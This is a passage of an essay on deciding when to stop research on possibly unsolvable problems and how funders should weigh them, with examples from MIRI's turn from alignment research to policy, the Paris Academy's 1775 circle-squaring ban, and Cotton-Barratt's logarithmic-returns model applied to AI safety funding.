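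None of this requires alignment to be impossible. Soares calls it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field" in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, but Yudkowsky doubted that civilization as it stands would succeed even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. The simple stopping rule compares a project with the resources it uses, whereas MIRI was comparing it with another project. When an organization has limited staff, continuing one project means giving up whatever those people could achieve elsewhere.

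Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

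Another critic, on LessWrong, thought that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. This is a good objection to treating their failure as evidence that the problem is extremely hard, since similar attempts tend to fail together. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's decision, which only requires success to be unlikely within about a decade. The critic replied that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did for Einstein. The two sides disagree mainly about $\lambda$ for approaches that nobody has tried yet.

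Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, said that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard it was. He worried that apparent progress on alignment, real or not, would destroy MIRI's credibility. A defender of MIRI's approach replied that bad predictions should count against MIRI, and that real, major progress would be a reason to be less confident in calling for a shutdown. This gives a condition for changing course again, but it is hard to apply because Yudkowsky doubts that our institutions can tell real alignment work from bogus work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that the case Yudkowsky and Soares present in their 2025 book lacks empirical support.

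In 2026 MIRI still holds that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a news channel about AI and reports six new papers on technical governance. MIRI also points to calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and more than a thousand employees. These suggest that the audience has grown, as MIRI hoped in 2024, though a series of incidents involving AI systems probably contributed a lot. MIRI wants development to stop until somebody solves alignment, so its policy work can give researchers more time but cannot replace their research.

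Other people are taking up foundational research again. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It plans to define safety goals precisely, design systems with guarantees that people can analyze, and prove which goals are impossible under stated assumptions. Like MIRI, its founders think time is limited, but they have drawn the opposite conclusion about how to use it. Researchers with a different background and tools may have a better chance than MIRI had in 2020, and their attempts will be less similar to the earlier ones.

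### Hamming's advice

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. He gave time travel, teleportation and antigravity as examples of problems with enormous consequences that nobody at Bell Labs worked on, because nobody knew how to attack them. Under the stopping rule, even a huge $V$ does not justify working on a problem if $\lambda$ is zero.

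Hamming's standard, that a problem is important only if you have a reasonable way to attack it, fits MIRI's position fairly well. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says the organization was scaling back its research and "looking for new angles of attack". By that standard, alignment had stopped being an important problem for MIRI, although its staff thought everyone's survival depended on it. "Ready to work on" would be a better term here than "important".

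The Greek geometers would have kept passing Hamming's test, because they always had another construction to try. So would people looking for larger networks to color the plane or working on geometric complexity theory, although the eventual proofs used neither approach. A plausible attack is some evidence that the work will succeed, but the goal may be impossible or the attack may be the wrong one.

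The test also leaves out the work of finding an attack. Hardly anyone could have named a promising attack on fully homomorphic encryption before Gentry found one. In Wu's model, putting resources into a new approach can be worthwhile before the solver knows what it will be. It seems reasonable to amend the test to allow a search for an attack when the solver has the resources, with a limit on how much to use.

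Hamming said that great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop their other work when a new idea seems to bear on one of them. This lets a researcher stop working on a problem without forgetting it.

### Stopping conditions to write down in advance

After years of work, it is tempting to raise the estimated value of a solution or to decide that success is just around the corner. A researcher can make this harder by writing down the following before she starts:

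1. The starting credence, the success rate, the value of a solution and the yearly cost, with the stopping date they imply. In the first example, that date is 8.7 years away, and at a five-year review the credence should be about 0.27.
2. The most time any one approach may take before she tries another, assuming the problem is as hard as she can reasonably imagine. In Wu's example this is 1.53. "It turned out to be harder than we thought" is then no reason to extend the limit.
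3. How many approaches must fail before she drops the problem itself, and what makes two approaches different enough to count separately.
4. A description of failure that an outsider could check. Private research needs this most, because nobody else will notice that it has stalled.
5. Any deadline, and the last date on which a new approach could start and still have a fair chance of meeting it.
6. The best other use of the same people and money. She should switch if it becomes clearly better, even if the present work still covers its cost.
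7. The events that would reopen the problem, such as a tool that makes the work five times faster or the refutation of an assumption, and the name of someone who will check for them every year.
8. Where to keep a record of what each approach tried and how it failed, so that anyone who returns with better tools can avoid repeating the work.

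## How funders can weigh problems that may be unsolvable

On 3 May 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining papers on squaring the circle, or constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using a straightedge and compass. Jacob (2005) writes in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the ban also covered angle trisection and perpetual motion. The published decision also named duplicating the cube, or constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one.

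When the Academy gave up on circle-squarers in 1775, nobody had proved that any of the three geometric problems was impossible. Wantzel proved in 1837 that trisecting the angle and doubling the cube were impossible. Ferdinand Lindemann did the same for squaring the circle in 1882, 107 years after the Academy's decision, by proving that $\pi$ is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

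### Was the Academy right?

The Academy had long been confident that the circle could not be squared. In 1701 its *Mémoires* stated that geometers would already have declared the problem impossible if they accepted strong likelihood in place of proof. In 1775 the Academy cited arguments by James Gregory and Isaac Newton that no general method squares every sector of a circle. These arguments made it plausible that the whole circle could not be squared either, but did not prove it.

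It also cited more than seventy years of experience. According to Jacob, it had received over 300 papers on the subject since 1686. The one that prompted the vote came from La Frainaye, a valet to the duke of Orléans, who claimed that $\pi$ was 256/81, or about 3.16, and believed that a number's square root is one eighth of the number. Archimedes had proved two thousand years earlier that $\pi$ is less than 3 1/7.

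Failed papers like these are almost no evidence that a problem is impossible. If each of the 300 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a solution, assuming one existed, their failure would lower a 50% credence that a solution exists to 49%. But they were a good reason to stop reading such papers, because the next one was very unlikely to contain a solution even if one existed, and someone had to spend time on it. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote six reports on ten papers by a single author that all contained the same mistake, and he later pushed for the ban.

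Other members thought they could teach the circle-squarers something. For more than ten years the astronomer Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat reviewed nearly all the papers. In 1775 he took over the Academy's astronomical yearbook and had much less time. Jacob thinks the ban probably came so late because Jeaurat had been willing to do the work.

So the Academy was right to stop reading these papers, but its rule was too broad. Read literally, the rule in the minutes excluded any paper on squaring the circle, even a proof that it cannot be done. The Academy could have made an exception for such proofs with little extra work.

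The case against perpetual motion was better because it gave a reason to expect every such machine to fail, including those nobody had tried. *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s early entry *Perpetual Movement* argues from mechanics that when bodies act on each other, any motion gained in one direction comes with an equal gain in the opposite direction.

### Logarithmic returns

A modern funder usually has better applicants than the Academy did, but still has to estimate whether a solution exists and whether the next grant will find it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first presented a simple model for this in 2014. In the model, each problem has a difficulty $D$, the total money needed to solve it, and spending less than $D$ achieves nothing.

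Nobody knows $D$, perhaps not even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore uses a difficulty distribution that is even on a logarithmic scale, giving each factor of ten the same probability. If the lowest plausible difficulty is $x$ and the highest is $y$, the chance that a total of $z$ is enough is

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Doubling total spending $z$ always adds the same amount, $\ln 2/\ln(y/x)$, to the chance of a solution. The expected benefit is this chance times the value of a solution, so it grows with the logarithm of spending. An extra dollar raises the chance by $1/(z\ln(y/x))$, so it does half as much good once total spending has doubled.

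This assumes that the problem is solvable. Let $q$ be the probability that it isn't. If a total of $z$ has already failed to produce a solution, the update formula gives a credence in solvability of

$$\frac{(1-q)\ln(y/z)}{(1-q)\ln(y/z)+q\ln(y/x)}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.5, the difficulty of a solvable version lies between $1 million and $10 billion, and funders have spent $10 million without success. They have covered one of the four factors of ten in that range, so the credence that the problem is solvable is $0.375/0.875$, or about 43%. Spending another $10 million has a 4.3% chance of success, so it is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about $230 million. Raising the total to $1 billion would give a 29% chance of success, and if that failed too, the credence would fall to 20%.

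The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Credence that the problem is solvable | Chance that the next $10 million solves it | Value a solution needs to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 4.3% | $230 million |
| Highest difficulty is $10 trillion | 46% | 2.3% | $430 million |
| $q$ is 0.9 | 8% | 0.8% | $1.3 billion |
| $q$ is 0.99 | 0.8% | 0.08% | $13 billion |
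| Funders have already spent $1 billion | 20% | 0.09% | $12 billion |

Making the hardest case a thousand times harder only halves the chance of success, while raising $q$, the probability that the problem has no solution, from 0.5 to 0.99 divides that chance by 57. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about perpetual motion, where the low probability of eventual success outweighs everything else. A funder with a week to study a problem like this should probably spend most of it estimating $q$.

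### When other people are also paying

If a problem is solvable, someone will often solve it eventually without the extra grant. The grant then mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt estimates the benefit of an extra dollar as

$$\frac{pB}{R\,\ln(y/z)},$$

where $B$ is the yearly benefit of a solution, $R$ is current yearly spending, and $p$ is the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches $y$. If the world spends $5 billion a year on a problem, an extra $5 billion brings the solution about a year closer. The effect is smaller if success comes later, when yearly spending has grown, which is where the logarithm comes from.

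He uses nuclear fusion as an example, with $R$ at $5 billion, $B$ at $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has increased a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then produces about $22 of benefit. These are rough guesses, and he presents them as a reason for a more careful calculation. With a 2% chance of success, the benefit would be less than a dollar.

### Is the distribution realistic?

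Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from whole fields. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a roughly steady rate while resources grew exponentially. US regulators have also approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing spending. Both findings cover only solved problems, so they don't help estimate how many problems have no solution. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study that found faster returns in young fields, with the number of leading contributors growing as the square root of the total.

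For a single problem, an even spread mostly expresses ignorance, and funders often know more. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a large predictable cost and an additional unknown one, where no amount below the predictable cost can be enough. There may also be a slow method that is certain to work, which limits how difficult the problem can be. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says nobody thought that going from $1 million to $2 million would noticeably raise the chance of vaccinating billions of people against Covid, but that going from $100 billion to $200 billion would.

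The post's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if spending doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the money, for the same chance. The post argues that most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than this, and that few are ten times more tractable than the baseline. It therefore recommends skepticism towards claims that one cause is hundreds of times more tractable than another.

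The post makes exceptions for problems that may have no solution and for those nobody knows how to attack. These exceptions matter a great deal here because, with $q$ at 0.99, the problem in the table has a 0.08% chance per doubling, which is outside the post's range. Low past spending can also be a warning. Another commenter considered adapting to extreme heat as an area for grants but rejected it because he could find no organizations to fund.

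### Why point estimates mislead

Funders sometimes rely on a single best guess of what a problem will cost to solve, instead of the whole distribution of possible costs. If they think a problem will take $100 million and expect others to spend $90 million, their own $10 million appears to decide whether it gets solved. But if the cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, the chance that it falls between $90 million and $100 million is only about 1%, even if the problem is certainly solvable.

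Multiplying an average value by an average chance of success is also a mistake when the two are related. Suppose a vague proposal is equally likely to lead to a routine project, worth $1 million with a 90% chance of success, or an ambitious one, worth $1 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected values of the two projects are $900,000 and $100,000, so the proposal is worth $500,000. Multiplying the average value, about $500 million, by the average chance, about 45%, gives $225 million, which is 450 times too high. A funder who imagines the ambitious project's value with the routine project's chance of success will arrive at $900 million, which is 1,800 times too high.

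AI alignment includes both making today's chatbots more reliable and controlling a superintelligence. Researchers can easily justify a proposal by the importance of controlling a superintelligence while citing a track record of improving chatbots.

### Bets that fail together

If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. But if they all address a problem that has a 50% chance of being solvable, and each has a 20% chance of success if it is, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 45%. Adding more projects cannot raise that chance above 50%.

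If the funder instead puts five projects into each of two such problems, and whether one is solvable is independent of whether the other is, the chance of at least one success is 56%. The expected number of successful projects is the same, so splitting the projects is better only if the funder cares more about getting at least one success than about solving one problem in particular.

Wu's model has the same dependence, since failure with one approach lowers the expected success rate of a new one. A funder should therefore ask what a set of projects has in common. Twenty alignment grants may look diverse because they go to different universities, but most could fail together if they all depend on people being able to reliably judge an AI's arguments.

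### Paying for an impossibility proof

A funder can also pay people to prove that the problem is unsolvable. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance it is. If a solution exists, each team looking for one has an independent 20% chance of finding it. If none exists, a team looking for an impossibility proof has a 20% chance of finding one. Funding two teams to look for a solution then has an 18% chance of settling the question, compared with 20% for funding one team to look for a solution and one to look for a proof.

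A solution is usually worth more than a proof that there isn't one, so the funder might still prefer two solution teams. But each additional solution team adds less, because an earlier team may already have succeeded. An eleventh team adds only 11% as much as the first. At that point, a first proof team is the better choice if a proof is worth more than 11% of a solution. A proof could be worth that much just by preventing years of wasted spending.

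A proof that alignment is impossible could be worth far more than the research budget it saved. Suppose that building superintelligence would lose 100 units if alignment is impossible and nothing otherwise, while never building it would lose 20 units of benefits. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible should go ahead, because the expected loss is 10 units rather than 20. If research has a 50% chance of finding a proof when alignment is impossible, it has a 5% chance overall of reducing the loss from 100 units to 20, so it is worth 4 units.

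The research is worth less if the government would ignore the proof. If the government's credence is already above 20%, it should stop without a proof, though a proof might still persuade other governments. The proof would also have to cover the systems that companies intend to build. Most existing impossibility arguments about alignment rule out a universal test or perfect control, so they would not justify banning a system that needs neither.

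### Long grants and freedom to fail

A scientist with a three-year grant has good reason to choose a project that will produce something in three years. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied whether longer and more forgiving support affects scientists' work. They looked at biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that appoints people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first renewal. The comparison group had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on the National Institutes of Health, whose grants are usually shorter and tied to specific projects.

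The economists compared each group's output before and after the appointments, giving more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the Hughes investigators. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age.

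The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists took more risks. But the Hughes Institute didn't assign the appointments at random, and it is good at spotting people who are about to do well. It also funds them generously, so some of the effect may come from money rather than patience. A biologist whose main idea fails can usually publish something else, which may not be true of someone trying to prove a single theorem.

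Manso had developed the theory behind the study in another 2011 paper. A worker can use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail at first. Paying for early success encourages the familiar method. To encourage exploration, an employer should tolerate early failure and reward later success. In some cases, the employer should even pay more for early failure than for early success.

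Patience alone is not enough when a problem may be unsolvable, because a funder could keep funding failure forever. Written stopping conditions can help. For example, a funder can promise not to judge the work for five years and specify at the start what would end the funding in the sixth.

### Why funded researchers try too few approaches

Wu extends his model to an investor and an entrepreneur who both want a solution as soon as possible. The entrepreneur bears the cost of coming up with new approaches, and the investor cannot see which approaches she is working on. He can only promise her a share of the value of success.

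A researcher who gets only a share of a result's value tries fewer new approaches than would be best for her and the funder together. Suppose a new approach would add 15 percentage points to the chance of a result worth $1 million and cost her $60,000 worth of effort. It is worth $150,000 in total, so she ought to try it. But if her share is 30%, it is worth only $45,000 to her, and she will keep working on the old approach.

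The best share also changes over time. If both people know how hard the problem is, the investor should offer her a larger share for early success and gradually reduce it. This encourages her to start new approaches early, and they remain available later. If the problem may be impossible, she also becomes discouraged as failures accumulate, and the investor may have to raise her share to keep her looking. Together, these effects can make the best share fall, rise and then fall again.

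This result is a theorem about contracts, not evidence about how scientists behave, and it leaves out contracts with deadlines. Academic researchers also seldom receive a share of what their results are worth. But they bear much of the burden of learning a new subject, and a grant committee may see the change of subject as a lack of focus. Funders could respond by paying for the first few months of an unfamiliar approach without requiring results. Unlike Wu's investor, they can often check afterwards whether the researcher tried it.

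### Prizes

A prize costs its sponsor little if nobody succeeds, which makes it attractive for problems that may be unsolvable, but the entrants pay for the failed attempts. In the example where $10 million buys a 4.3% chance of success, a sensible entrant would want a prize of more than $230 million. A prize of $1 million would mostly attract people who already wanted to work on the problem and people who badly overestimate their chances.

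The Academy knew the second group well. Jacob found that about a tenth of the circle-squarers asked for a reward, although there was no prize. Some believed that Emperor Charles V had promised 100,000 écus. Others had read in the newspapers about a real prize for finding longitude at sea and thought it was for squaring the circle.

Finding longitude was a good subject for a prize because the sponsors could test a method on a ship and did not need to know what kind of method would work. In 1714 Britain offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, and John Harrison eventually solved the problem with a very accurate clock. Mathematical proofs are also easy to check, but methods for aligning superintelligence are not, so ARC's 2022 contest relied on researchers to judge each proposal.

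A sponsor unsure whether a problem is solvable can offer a prize for either a solution or a proof that none exists. One circle-squarer, Tondu de Nangis, tried to claim a reward on these terms in 1745. He insisted that he had proved either that his construction worked or that none could, but he would have had to specify which.

A prize for finding errors can also work. In the 1720s a doctor in Lyon named Mathulon offered nearly 3,000 gold coins to anyone who could refute his squaring of the circle. François Nicole, a member of the Academy, did so in 1727. Mathulon was not convinced, and a court had to make him pay. Today's sponsors should name an independent judge and set the money aside before offering a prize.

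Grants suit work that people cannot afford to do unfunded, or whose success is hard to define in advance. A funder can combine grants with a prize by giving grants for new approaches and awarding the prize to whoever settles the question.

### How alignment funders divide their money

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied logarithmic returns to AI safety. It compared work for a scenario where human-level AI arrives within twenty years with work for one where it arrives in the following fifty. The early scenario seemed less likely, but it would receive less research in total, so each extra year of work on it would count for more.

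Researchers at his institute gave median estimates that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later case, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth of the research. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 makes work on the early case about three times as valuable. If present work is instead assumed to attract future work, work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates are old, and many people have since come to expect such AI much sooner. If both cases were equally likely and nothing else changed, work on the early case would be 15 times as valuable under the first calculation and 3 times as valuable under the second.

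Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* describes plans for three scenarios, based on how hard AI safety proves to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely enough, and misuse is a bigger concern. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a major scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves. Anthropic wrote that it would then try to show that safety methods do not work and urge the world to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

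This is a sensible portfolio, because extra research is most useful in the intermediate scenario and evidence of failure is most useful in the pessimistic one. The essay also recommended acting as if the pessimistic scenario could be true until there was enough evidence against it. But the essay gave no threshold for concluding that this scenario was true, and a company that sells AI has a strong financial reason not to reach that conclusion. An outside body applying a test written in advance would be more convincing.

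The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and had selected about 60 proposals to fund. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and invites proposals from complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science as well as machine learning. If returns to research are logarithmic, it makes sense to recruit from fields that have done little work on alignment. Methods from different fields are also less likely to share a hidden assumption, though they will all fail if the problem has no solution.

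Coefficient Giving, a large US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that it was open to funding projects more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The areas ranged from experiments on deceptive models to theoretical work, close to ARC's, on estimating rare misbehavior.

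### Paying for more time

Some people think this money should go to slowing AI development. The halt that MIRI wants would help if alignment is impossible, in which case research on a solution is useless. It would also help if alignment is solvable but would take too long to solve.

Suppose the numbers in the funding example describe alignment, with $10 million spent so far, and that other funders will bring the total to $1 billion before superintelligence arrives. Research then has a 29% chance of succeeding in time. An extra $10 million raises that chance by only 0.06 percentage points, because other funders are already spending so much. A delay long enough for total spending to reach $2 billion would raise the chance by 4.3 points, about seventy times as much.

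Suppose the funder could instead give the $10 million to a campaign for a halt that lasts until someone solves alignment. The halt would matter in the 71% of cases in which research otherwise fails. If preventing a disaster this way is half as good as solving alignment, the campaign needs only about a 0.17% chance of success to be as valuable as the research.

People who prefer to fund research can answer that even 0.17% may be too optimistic for one campaign, since a lasting halt would require cooperation between rival governments. A halt in only one country could leave development to less careful companies elsewhere. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI and might hold back alignment research that needs more advanced models to study. Research can also make a halt more likely by producing convincing demonstrations of danger or an impossibility proof.

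One can also object to treating alignment research as a single fund. If $1 billion will go to familiar methods and almost nothing to a promising new one, a grant for the new method could do much more than the average grant. The case for funding a slowdown is therefore strongest when a funder's only alternative is to add to research that already has plenty of money.
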